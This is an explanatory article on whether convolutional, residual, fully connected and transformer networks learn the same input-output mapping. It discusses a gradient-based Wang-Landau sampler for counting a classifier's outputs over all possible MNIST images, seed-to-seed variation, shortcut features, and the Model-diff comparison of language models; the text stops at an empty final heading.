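# Do different neural network architectures learn the same input-output mapping?

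## What it means for two networks to learn the same mapping

A neural network that classifies images is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by computing the network's outputs on labelled examples, measuring the error, changing the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeating this many thousands of times. The architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect, stays fixed during training. Researchers often find that networks with quite different architectures reach similar accuracy when trained on the same examples, but similar accuracy doesn't establish that the networks have learned the same function.

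In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small convolutional network and a much deeper residual network to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwritten digits. The first network got 97.8% of test images right and the second 100%. This accuracy does not mean that they had learned the same thing, or that either had learned the shapes of the digits. After estimating the networks' outputs over the whole space of possible images, Liu and colleagues suspected that both relied on dark backgrounds, though comparing architectures was not their aim.

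An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels. A two-class classifier that distinguishes 0s from 1s assigns each image a single number, the logit. A positive logit means "1" and a negative logit means "0", and the further the logit is from zero, the more confident the classification. This function has a value for every possible image, including an all-black square and random static. There are 256 to the power 784 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. The input-output mapping is this entire function, and the test images sample only a tiny part of it.

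### Four architectures

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 pixels by 3, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps, so their units depend on larger areas of the original image. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related (locality) and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting in other parts.

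A network must turn its feature maps into a logit, and *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling for this step, which passes on only the average of each map. This pooling has no trainable weights and discards information about where a pattern occurred. In the small network that Liu and colleagues used, one linear layer follows the pooling. Averaging and linear weighting give the same result in either order, so the logit of such a network is, up to a constant, the average over all positions of a score that depends on a small window around each position. A function of this form can add up dark pixels very easily, but checking whether a stroke closes into a loop is harder because no single window is large enough to contain the loop.

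A residual network is also convolutional. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, grouped the layers into blocks, each of which computes

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F(x) is the result of its own layers. The path that carries x past those layers is a skip connection, and in its basic form it adds no weights. The motive was a difficulty in training deep networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than a plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). Its error was higher on the training images too, although the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and let its spare layers pass their input through unchanged. With skip connections the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%. At 18 layers they made almost no difference: 27.88% against 27.94%. He and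 colleagues expected stacks of layers to be able to approximate the same functions with or without the skip connections, and attributed the gain to easier learning.

They called these paths "shortcut connections", and the name is still common. It is confusing because the same literature also uses "shortcut" for something unrelated, a cue that gives a network the right answers on familiar data but isn't what the task is about. Having skip connections doesn't determine whether a network depends on such cues.

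In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambles the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule, rearranging the first layer's weights in the same way exactly undoes the scrambling, so the task is no harder than before. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) contrasts this with convolution, which performs much worse after such a permutation because its filters depend on neighbouring pixels staying next to each other.

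The later vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers with one shared linear map, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. Attention layers then combine information from all the patches, in proportions that depend on their contents. At the start of training, the position codes hold no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of an image from data. When trained only on ImageNet without strong regularisation, these networks were a few percentage points less accurate than residual networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, they matched or beat the residual networks.

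Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, later shrank the patches to single pixels, which removes locality from the design. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a transformer's accuracy rose from 83.7% with two-by-two patches to 86.4% with single pixels. Locality is therefore not necessary for high accuracy, even if it is useful in practice.

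| Architecture | Locality | Same weights at every position | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | yes | yes | no |
| Residual | yes | yes | yes |
| Fully connected | no | no | no |
| Vision transformer | within each patch | yes, patch by patch | yes |

A vision transformer thus differs from a plain convolutional network in several ways. Only the networks in the first two rows of the table differ from each other in just one way, and only if they have the same depth and width, as the pairs that He and colleagues built did.

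### Four senses of "the same"

In the weakest sense, two networks have learned the same mapping if they have equal accuracy. Two classifiers that each get 97.8% of the test images right may fail on the same 2.2%, or they may fail on entirely different images and so disagree on 4.4%. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Banerjee et al., 2023) illustrates this with a drawing of two different boundaries that separate the classes equally well.

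Two networks literally learn the same mapping if they give equal outputs on all inputs. Equal outputs on the test images is a weaker claim, and it is weaker still if it covers only the predicted classes and not the logits. Saying that two networks rely on the same cue is a different kind of claim, about what their outputs respond to. Researchers can test it by changing the cue, keeping the rest of the image the same as far as possible, and checking whether each network's output changes.

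Networks with equal outputs on all inputs are the same in every one of these senses, but networks that are the same in one of the other senses can still have different outputs on some inputs. For example, two networks can both depend on how dark the background is but use different thresholds, and so disagree about many images. Two networks can also agree on every test image while depending on different cues.

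A small invented example shows how. Suppose that every 1 in the data has at least 650 black pixels, every 0 has at most 600, every 1 is a single open stroke and every 0 is a closed loop. Let n be the number of black pixels in an image, and let s be +1 for an open stroke and −1 for a closed loop. Now consider the family of classifiers

logit = a × (n − 625) + b × s

with a and b zero or positive, and not both zero. With b = 0 the classifier only counts black pixels. With a = 0 it only looks at shape. Every member of the family classifies all the data correctly, and so does every mixture of the two rules. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

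The counting rule classifies a small, thin 0 with 700 black pixels as a 1, while the shape rule classifies it as a 0. Its logit is 75a − b, so a mixture's answer depends on the weights. The counting rule also classifies an all-black square, which has 784 black pixels, as a 1 with very high confidence. The shape rule doesn't give a sensible answer for a square with no stroke in it. A trained network still has to output some number for that square, but the training data doesn't determine which.

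### Shortcut features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of this problem. Of all possible decision rules, some fit the training data. Some of those also work on new data from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set measures, and only some of these keep working when the data change in ways that should not matter to the task. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails after such a change, and a shortcut feature is the cue it uses. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the intended task, so counting black pixels would be a good solution if the task were to measure ink.

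Their own demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Stars were also larger than moons, so a network could have told them apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels. A three-layer fully connected network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category, which showed that it had used location.

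A footnote in the same article goes too far in saying that a convolutional network would be prevented from taking this shortcut "by design". *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a network with a single convolutional layer, followed by pooling over the whole image, that learned to classify a patch perfectly by its location. It could do this because filters behave differently at the edge of an image, where part of the filter hangs over the border. Elsewhere, Geirhos and colleagues write more carefully that convolutions make location harder to use. An architecture usually makes some rules easier to learn than others but makes few impossible to learn.

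Architecture is also only one influence among several. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of inductive bias, the set of assumptions that determine which solutions a network can learn and how readily:

- the architecture;
- the training data, which may or may not contain a usable shortcut;
- the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces (the usual one for classification gives little reason to go on learning after a simple predictor has been found);
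- the optimisation method, since the usual methods favour simple functions and the size of the training steps affects which patterns a network picks up.

Two networks may share a shortcut because they were trained with the same data, loss and optimiser, so similar behaviour is poor evidence that architecture does not matter. Differences in behaviour may be due to chance rather than architecture.

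### The seed baseline

Even two training runs of one architecture on the same data produce different functions, because they start from different random weights and use the examples in a different order. Both depend on a number called the seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet and varied only the seed. The accuracies were almost identical, at 75.9% with a spread of about 0.1 of a percentage point. But on average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet validation images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and poses.

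Suppose one of these networks disagrees with a new architecture of equal accuracy on 16% of the ImageNet images. Two runs of the old architecture would disagree just as often, so the result is no evidence that architecture affects the mapping. A difference counts as architectural only if it exceeds the difference between two seeds of one architecture, with data and training held equal.

The baseline has to come from the same measurement as the comparison, because some quantities vary far more than others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change alters the classification. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy in earlier work. The error bar usually reported with an accuracy figure reflects only the chance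 involved in drawing the test items, so it cannot serve as the baseline. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, that error was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

Architectures also differ in how closely separate training runs of the same architecture agree. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues measured how often two runs predict the same class at points on planes drawn through three training images. With the same optimiser, pairs of 18-layer residual networks agreed at 83.7% of the points and pairs of vision transformers at 75.1%. Changing the optimiser lowered the figure for the residual networks to 79.8%. A fair comparison of two architectures therefore needs to measure how much runs of each one differ under the same training method.

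"The same training method" is hard to define. Somepalli and colleagues searched for a good learning rate separately for each architecture, which is reasonable because a rate that suits one network can make another train poorly. But tuning each network with equal effort can still leave them with different settings and unequal accuracy. Their vision transformer reached 75.5% accuracy and their residual network 95.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8% of the test images, whatever cues they use.

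Some differences between architectures are clearly larger than the variation between random seeds. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an MLP with a network that has a symmetry built into its design, on a task of pushing an object to a target orientation. Over five seeds, the MLP's error grew by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees on orientations absent from training, while the other network's error changed by −3.8 to +0.3 degrees. Five seeds is a small sample, but the two ranges are well separated.

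### Outputs and internal features

The comparisons so far are of outputs, but one can also compare the activations of two networks' hidden layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call the first kind of comparison functional similarity and the second representational similarity. If two networks produce different outputs, their activations must also differ at some hidden layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Networks with similar outputs can still have different hidden activations.

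Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden values. If one network multiplies its input x by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies it by 6 and then by 1, both compute 6x, but the hidden value is 2x in the first and 6x in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out in full for networks with two linear layers, where the hidden layer is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer to QW₁x but leaves the output the same. Two networks can also have the same hidden layer and compute different functions, if they share W₁ but differ in W₂.

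A network's hidden representations can vary greatly without changing the mapping it learns. For example, Braun and colleagues found weights that let a network perfectly solve a task of placing items in a hierarchy, while its hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

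## How a network's outputs are counted over every possible image

The comparison of the two digit classifiers depends on estimating how many of all possible images receive each logit. There are far too many images for a computer to check one by one. Liu and colleagues built a sampler, the Gradient-based Wang-Landau algorithm, that changes an image one pixel at a time over millions of steps and estimates the counts from the logits it records. It combines a counting method from physics with a machine-learning method for choosing which pixel to change.

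### The output distribution

Write y(x) for the logit that a network gives to image x. The output distribution is then

ρ(z) = the number of images x with y(x) = z

Every image counts once, whether it shows a digit or static. Because logits can take almost any value, Liu and colleagues grouped them into 400 bins of width 1, from −300 to 100. The counts are far too large to store directly, so the sampler works with the natural logarithm of each count, S(z) = ln ρ(z). A bin whose S is 10 higher than another's holds e^10, or about 22,000, times as many images.

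The output distribution is the counterpart of the density of states, a quantity physicists have long needed, so methods for estimating one also apply to the other. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each atom in a grid points up or down, and every arrangement of the grid has an energy. The density of states is the number of arrangements with a given energy, and its logarithm is the entropy. For a network, images replace the arrangements and logits replace the energies.

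The choice to give every image equal weight has a large effect on the result. Almost all possible images look like random noise, so the tall parts of the histogram show how a network responds to noise. Images a person would recognise as digits make up a tiny fraction of any bin.

### Why random images are not enough

Suppose we estimate a histogram by drawing images at random and recording their outputs. The images have 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, and the output is the number of white pixels. A random image has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so practically all of a billion random images would have between 300 and 480. A thin handwritten digit might have 130, and fewer than one random image in 10^80 has that few. Random drawing would give a good estimate of the middle of the histogram but no information about the part that contains the digits.

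Standard Monte Carlo samplers can concentrate on rare images, but the user must choose in advance how strongly to favour them. Here the right choice depends on how rare the images are, which is what the sampler is meant to measure. These samplers also tend to get stuck in one region of the image space when a wide stretch of improbable images separates it from the others.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

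In 2001 the physicists Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, showed how to learn the counts during the walk itself. The algorithm keeps two histograms, which both start at zero. S holds the current estimate of the log counts, and H records how often the walk has visited each bin. Each step has three parts:

1. The sampler proposes a changed image x′, for example by picking a random pixel and giving it a random value.
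2. It moves to x′ with probability min(1, exp(S_x − S_x′)), where S_x is the current estimate for the bin that contains x. Otherwise it stays at x.
3. It adds a fixed amount, ln f, to S in the bin where it now is, and adds 1 to H in the same bin.

Under this rule, the walk visits each image in proportion to exp(−S). Every visit to a bin raises its S and makes the next visit less likely, which pushes the walk out of bins with many images and into bins with few. If S equals the true log counts, an image in a bin of a million images gets a millionth of the weight of an image that is alone in its bin. All bins then receive the same number of visits.

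The counts can be worked out by hand for three-pixel images in which each pixel is black or white and the output is the number of white pixels. Of the eight possible images, one has output 0, three have output 1, three have output 2 and one has output 3. The sampler should find these counts.

The walk starts at the all-black image with ln f = 1. Any flip gives an image with one white pixel, and since S is zero everywhere, the sampler accepts the move and raises S for output 1 to 1. If the next four flips lead to outputs 2, 1, 2 and 1, the sampler is certain to accept them all, and S for outputs 0 to 3 becomes 0, 3, 2 and 0. If the next flip restores the all-black image, S for its output rises to 1. Every flip from there leads back to output 1, which the walk has already visited three times, so the sampler accepts with probability exp(1 − 3), or 14%. Each rejection counts as another visit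 to the all-black image, so after one rejection the probability rises to exp(2 − 3), or 37%.

The true values of S are 0, ln 3, ln 3 and 0, where ln 3 is about 1.10. With these, the sampler leaves the all-black image with probability 1/3 at each step. From an image with one white pixel, it returns to the all-black image with probability 1/3, because it picks the white pixel a third of the time and always accepts that flip. These moves balance, and each of the four outputs gets a quarter of the visits. Drawing images at random would produce the all-black image only an eighth of the time.

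While ln f is 1, S changes in whole units and cannot settle at 1.10. The sampler therefore runs until H is roughly flat, then resets H to zero, halves ln f and starts another round with the current S. Wang and Landau counted H as flat if every bin had at least 80% of the average number of visits, and they stopped when ln f fell below 10^−8, which takes 27 halvings from 1. Physicists still use this schedule. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics* (2026), for example, follows it with a stricter threshold of 90%.

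Liu and colleagues used a looser test, counting H as flat if the difference between the fullest and emptiest bins was smaller than the average number of visits per bin. Three bins with 55, 100 and 145 visits pass this test but fail the 80% rule. Nobody knows beforehand which logits a neural network can produce, and a bin that no image can reach stays at zero. Any flatness test therefore has to leave out bins that the walk has never entered, so it can't detect that the walk has missed a whole range of logits.

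The acceptance rule uses only differences in S, so the algorithm finds only relative counts. Converting these to absolute counts requires the total number of possible images, which is 8 for the three-pixel images and 256 to the power 784 for MNIST-sized ones.

### Choosing the pixel with the gradient

The counting rule gives rare outputs enough weight, but the sampler still has to find images that produce them. A random change to one pixel of a static image almost always gives another static image with nearly the same logit. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the random choice of pixel with a method called Gibbs-With-Gradients.

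Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, designed this method for sampling images in proportion to exp(g(x)), where g is some differentiable function. Ideally the sampler would know how much each possible flip changes g, but for 784 pixels this would take 784 evaluations per step. The gradient of g, which a computer can obtain for all pixels in one pass, gives an estimate of every change at once. For pixels with values 0 and 1, the estimated effect of flipping pixel i is

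d_i = (1 − 2x_i) × ∂g/∂x_i

The sampler picks pixel i with probability proportional to exp(d_i / 2). The exponent uses half of d_i because a sampler that favours increases in g too strongly proposes moves that it would rarely propose in reverse, and the acceptance rule then rejects most of them. With 256 grey levels, the sampler chooses both a pixel and its new value, from 784 × 255 = 199,920 possible changes.

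To combine this with the counting method, Liu and colleagues set g(x) = −S(y(x)), so that images in rarely visited bins have a high g. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∂g/∂x_i = −S′(z) × ∂y/∂x_i

The first factor is the slope of the S histogram at the current logit, which the sampler gets by interpolating between bins. The second is how sensitive the network's logit is to the pixel. If S is lower in the bins just above the current logit, the slope is negative, and the sampler favours changes that raise the logit.

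Guided proposals would distort the counts if the sampler accepted them by the old rule, because it now proposes some moves more often than their reverses. The new rule corrects for this:

A(x → x′) = min(1, exp(S_x − S_x′) × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and q(x | x′) is the probability of proposing the way back.

The three-pixel images show why the correction is necessary. Suppose S already has its true values and the sampler uses the exact changes in g instead of gradient estimates. From an image with one white pixel, flipping that pixel raises g by 1.10, and flipping either of the others leaves g unchanged. The weights are √3, 1 and 1, so the sampler proposes the all-black image with probability 0.46, compared with 0.33 for a random choice. From the all-black image, all three flips have equal weight. Under the old rule, the sampler would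 leave the all-black image with probability 0.33 and return to it from output 1 with probability 0.46, so it would visit output 0 about 1.4 times as often as output 1 and overestimate output 0's count. The new rule raises the probability of leaving to 0.46, so the sampler visits both outputs equally often.

In principle, then, the network's gradients affect how quickly the sampler finds rare images and have no effect on the final counts.

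### How accurate the estimate is

Liu and colleagues checked the sampler on a problem small enough to count every possible image. They cropped MNIST's 0s and 1s, shrank them to 5 by 5 pixels and made each pixel black or white. There are 2^25 such images, about 33.6 million, and a computer can run a network on all of them. They trained a small convolutional network that reached 99.7% test accuracy, and the sampler's histogram of the network's outputs matched the complete count almost exactly.

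This is good evidence that the combined rules work, but the full problem is far harder. S can span at most 17.3 (the logarithm of 2^25) on the 5-by-5 images, compared with up to 4,347 on full-size images with 256 grey levels.

The gradient version was much faster on the full-size images. With random pixel changes, the older sampler covered only logits from about −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, over around ten days. The gradient version covered −55 to 18 within two rounds. Liu and colleagues had first confirmed on a 16-by-16 Ising model that their implementation of the older sampler was correct, so a programming error is unlikely to explain its slowness.

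Covering the range of logits is easier than getting the counts right, however, and one of their numbers must be wrong. They report that images with a logit of about 18 are rarer than those in the most common bin by a factor of e^5500. There are only about e^4347 possible images, so no bin can hold e^5500 times as many as another non-empty bin. The histogram came from the fifth round, and its heights had evidently not converged. The sampled images are more trustworthy than the heights because each is a real image whose logit the network computed directly. One can also check which logits are most common by drawing images at random.

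There is also no proof that the sampler converges. *Understanding and Improving the Wang-Landau Algorithm* proves convergence for the original method, and *The Wang-Landau algorithm reaches the flat histogram criterion in finite time* (Jacob and Ryder, 2011) proves that some versions eventually pass the flatness test. The theory of Gibbs-With-Gradients assumes that g stays fixed, but in the combined sampler, g and the proposals change with every update of S. Liu and colleagues list the missing proof as a limitation. They also say that the sampler was still converging on the residual network, and they draw no conclusions from the heights of that network's histogram.

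Even for the original algorithm, a flat H does not guarantee an accurate S. Lee, Okabe and Landau, in *Convergence and Refinement of the Wang-Landau Algorithm*, found that the fluctuations in H level off at a value proportional to 1/√(ln f). Each visit adds ln f to S, so the error in S is proportional to √(ln f). Running a round for longer does not reduce this error, and halving ln f reduces it only by a factor of about 1.4. Halving too early can also leave errors that later updates are too small to correct. *Kinetic Flat-Histogram Simulations of Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Processes* (2025) still lists this saturation of the error as a common problem. Belardinelli and Pereyra propose one remedy in *Fast Algorithm to Calculate Density of States*, which is to shrink the update in proportion to 1/t, where t is the running time, once the walk has run long enough.

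Another way to improve the estimate is to split the range of outputs into overlapping regions, run a separate walk in each and let neighbouring walks exchange their current states. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) did this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Liu and colleagues had held the weights fixed and counted images, but Pakman and colleagues held a set of images fixed and estimated how many settings of a network's weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. Mele and colleagues (2024) also counted weight settings, in *Density of states in neural networks*. Such studies describe the networks that an architecture could become, but not what any one trained network does across its inputs.

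### What the histogram leaves out

Even an exact output distribution does not determine the input-output mapping. Over the three-pixel images, the number of white pixels and the number of black pixels have the same output distribution, although they are different functions.

| White pixels in the image | Number of images | First output (white) | Second output (black) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
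| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both functions give the counts 1, 3, 3, 1, so their output distributions are identical, but their outputs differ on all eight images. This distribution is shared by 1,120 functions on the eight images, one for each way of assigning one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3 to them.

The same thing can happen with full-size networks. Any digit classifier can be modified to turn each image into its photographic negative before classifying it. Each image has exactly one negative, so the new classifier has the same output distribution as the old one. If the old classifier gave high logits to images with dark backgrounds, the new one would give them to images with bright backgrounds, but the histograms would not show this difference.

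If accurate histograms for two networks differ, the networks compute different functions. Matching histograms don't show that the functions are the same, because the networks could still give different outputs for every image.

Representative inputs, the images that the sampler saves from each bin, recover part of the missing information. In the three-pixel case, the representative input for output 3 is all white for one function and all black for the other, which shows that the functions differ. In a follow-up study on language models, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) had people score about 30 sampled texts per bin for whether they made sense. They weighted each bin's average score by the output distribution to estimate how much of the text a model rates as probable makes sense. This measures how well each model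 agrees with people, but two models could get equal scores even if the texts sampled from one are rare or absent among those sampled from the other.

### Counting the differences between two models

To compare two models on individual inputs, one has to run both on the same input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, did so for language models. Their output is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low for a text if the model assigns it a high probability. For models A and B, the difference on text x is

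D(x) = NLL_A(x) − NLL_B(x)

and the method estimates how many texts have each value of D. Applied to the white-pixel and black-pixel functions, such a count gives the last column of the table above, with nothing at zero. Two identical functions would have all eight images at zero.

Ten thousand random images are enough to estimate how often two image classifiers disagree over all possible images to within about a percentage point, without a special sampler. But nearly all possible images look like static, so the estimate would only describe how the classifiers treat static. Similarly, testing two language models on random sequences of words would show little about how they treat ordinary text. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted the count to texts with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) in a chosen low range. Very low values were not useful because they belong mostly to texts that repeat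 the same few words.

Each model has its own set of texts in this range. The method samples texts from model A's set and scores them with model B, then samples from B's set and scores those with A. It uses parallel tempering, which runs several walks biased toward low NLL to different degrees, then reweights the results to correct for this bias.

The two samples are not directly comparable because their sizes depend on how long each walk ran. The method corrects for this by dividing each sample's counts by the number of its texts that fall in both models' ranges, since the set of shared texts is the same whichever model the sampling starts from. In an example from *Model-diff*, A has 5 texts in its range, B has 6, and 4 of these are shared. B gives a higher NLL to 3 of A's texts and a lower one to 2, while A gives a lower NLL to 3 of B's texts and a higher one to 3, so the true ratio is 3:2:3:3.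 Suppose a sample of 100 draws from A splits 60 to 40 and contains 80 shared texts, while a sample of 300 from B splits 150 to 150 and contains 200 shared texts. Dividing gives 60/80 : 40/80 : 150/200 : 150/200, which equals the true ratio of 3:2:3:3.

To check their sampling method, Liu and colleagues trained two small transformers to produce strings of eight digits whose sum is a multiple of 30. There are 10^8 possible strings, few enough to enumerate. The sampled ratio was 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, and the true ratio was 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73. Both transformers produced valid strings 100% of the time, but their NLLs for the same string differed by up to 0.9.

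The main comparisons used published language models on texts of 25 or 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first count in each row is set to 1.

| A and B | A's texts, higher NLL from B | A's texts, lower NLL from B | B's texts, lower NLL from A | B's texts, higher NLL from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
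| Llama and Llama 2, 25 tokens | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

In every pair, each model gave almost all the texts from the other's range a higher NLL than the other model did. The large number in the second row also reflects the sizes of the two sets, because at 100 tokens GPT-2 medium has about thirty times as many texts in the range as GPT-2 small. Liu and colleagues looked at the 25-token texts with the largest differences. The texts from GPT-2 small that GPT-2 medium scored as improbable included database entries, and the texts from GPT-2 medium that GPT-2 small scored as improbable included some about media decoders and computer hardware.

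Some of this mutual disagreement is probably due to how the texts were selected. A text enters A's sample because A gives it an unusually low NLL, and a second model that lacks A's quirks will usually give it a higher one. Two training runs of the same architecture might show the same pattern, but the study did not include such a pair. It did compare GPT-2 small with a copy that had a little random noise added to every weight. The original gave a lower NLL than the copy to almost all the texts in each model's sample, so the disagreement was not mutual. The method can therefore distinguish a damaged copy from a separately trained model, but it has not yet separated the effect of architecture from that of the random seed.

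### Other ways to examine rare inputs

Since 2024, most new samplers of this kind have been built for language models, to estimate the probability of rare and possibly harmful outputs. The method in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) closely resembles the gradient-based sampler. It picks a random position in a text, uses the gradient to favour replacement tokens that make the rare output more likely, and corrects for the uneven proposals with the same kind of ratio. It weights inputs by a stated probability distribution instead of equally. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) moves the search from the tokens to the model's internal activations, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples whole completions. These methods estimate how often one model produces a given kind of output,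 and comparing two models would need a further step like the one in *Model-diff*.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without sampling. The method works for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. Extending it to trained networks is an open problem because training gives the weights structure that the calculation would have to account for.

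Exact methods avoid the question of convergence but are limited by the size of the problem. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) studies whether two networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, choose the same class for every input in a given region. This problem is coNP-complete. A single input on which the networks disagree proves that they differ, but no known algorithm can efficiently prove agreement in every case. *PREMAP* (2024) computes a guaranteed lower bound, such as "at least 90%", on the share of an input region that a network maps to a given set of outputs. In principle, the same method could bound the share of inputs on which two classifiers nearly agree, if they were joined into one network that outputs the difference between their logits.

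## Whole-input comparisons of convolutional, residual and fully connected networks

Liu and colleagues used this sampler on their two digit classifiers, the small convolutional network and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. Both networks gave strongly negative logits to enormous numbers of unrecognisable images, which means they classified these images as the digit 0 with great confidence. The researchers had expected a histogram with a tall peak near a logit of 0, for images that resemble neither digit, and a small peak on each side for the digits.

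### The two digit classifiers

Both networks first encode each pixel as a one-hot code, a list of 256 numbers with a 1 in the place of the pixel's grey level and a 0 everywhere else. A layer of 3-by-3 filters then reduces this code to three numbers per position. The networks have no built-in information that grey level 200 is close to 201. But pixels that are exactly black have their own weights, so the networks can easily express a rule that counts them.

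After this stage, the convolutional network has two more convolutional layers, with 32 and 128 filters, followed by average pooling and one linear layer. That comes to about 45,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a standard ResNet-18. The two networks differ in depth and width as well as in skip connections. The shared input stage may itself make them behave alike.

For the convolutional network, the estimated number of images is highest at a logit of about −55 and falls steadily up to 18, the highest logit the sampler found. The test digits have logits between −20 and 12. A logit of −20 means a probability of two in a billion that the image is a 1, and at −55 the probability is about one in 10^24. So the network classifies typical static as a 0 more confidently than it classifies any real 0 in the test set. The older sampler never got far from −55, which supports this location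 for the peak because random pixel changes tend to lead to the most common kind of image.

For ResNet-18, the first round of sampling covered logits from about −220 to −33. The histogram had a cliff there, which Liu and colleagues thought might come from a sharp local minimum in the network's output. They then sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately because it contains the test digits' logits.

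| | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 97.8% | 100% |
| Logits reached | −55 to 18 | −220 to −33, then −30 to 20 in a separate run |
| Most common logit | about −55 | not established |
| Darker backgrounds at higher logits | yes | only between −30 and 20 |
| Recognisable digits among the samples | none | none |

### Darker backgrounds at higher logits

To see what kinds of images produce each logit, Liu and colleagues divided the convolutional network's logits into ranges 5 units wide and saved 200 images from each range, one after every 50,000 pixel changes. They found no recognisable digits at strongly positive or strongly negative logits. If 200 independent images from a range include no digits, then with 95% confidence digits make up less than about 1.5% of the images in that range.

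However, more of the images had a black background at higher logits. Liu and colleagues based their suspicion about dark backgrounds on this trend. ResNet-18's images at logits from −30 to 20 showed similar patterns, with broader noisy boundaries.

The sampler's starting images probably don't explain this trend. Each round starts from a test digit, which already has a black background, but the sampler then makes 50,000 changes, or about 64 per pixel. Little of the starting image would remain unless the sampler concentrated those changes on a few pixels.

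It is harder to tell whether the trend reflects the background or the amount of ink. In MNIST, almost everything outside the stroke is black, so an image with a dark background also has many black pixels and little ink. A network that responds to either cue would produce the same trend.

The images show that a network can give a high logit without a digit's shape, but not that it ignores shape. A representative input is a typical image for its logit, so it will usually lack a digit's shape if most images with that logit do. In an image with 650 black pixels, there are about e^355 ways to place the other 134, and only a minute share of these form a single stroke. If a network's logit depends on both the number of black pixels and the presence of a stroke, an image without a stroke can reach the same logit with some extra black pixels. Unless the stroke has a very large weight, such images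 will be far more common than those with a stroke, and the sampler would return dark, shapeless images even though the network uses shape.

ResNet-18's accuracy is also evidence against a pure counting rule. Handwriting varies in thickness, and some thin 0s have more black pixels than some thick 1s. No threshold on the number of black pixels could classify all of these correctly. ResNet-18 made no mistakes on the test set, so it must have used something else, at least for the difficult cases. The convolutional network misclassified 2.2% of the test digits, so its accuracy is weaker evidence against a counting rule. One could check whether it uses such a rule by finding the best threshold on black pixels and comparing its accuracy and mistakes with the network's.

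The results differed on the smaller version of the task, which used 5-by-5 black-and-white images. Liu and colleagues' convolutional network gave most of these images logits around −5. Representative inputs with positive logits had white pixels in the centre, and those with very negative logits had black pixels there. This fits the shapes of the digits, since a 1 passes through the centre of the image and a 0 leaves it empty. The sampler can evidently reveal a shape-related cue when few pixels separate the classes. The cropped images also have much less background than the full ones, so the importance of darkness may depend on MNIST's wide black margins.

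### How far the comparison of the two networks goes

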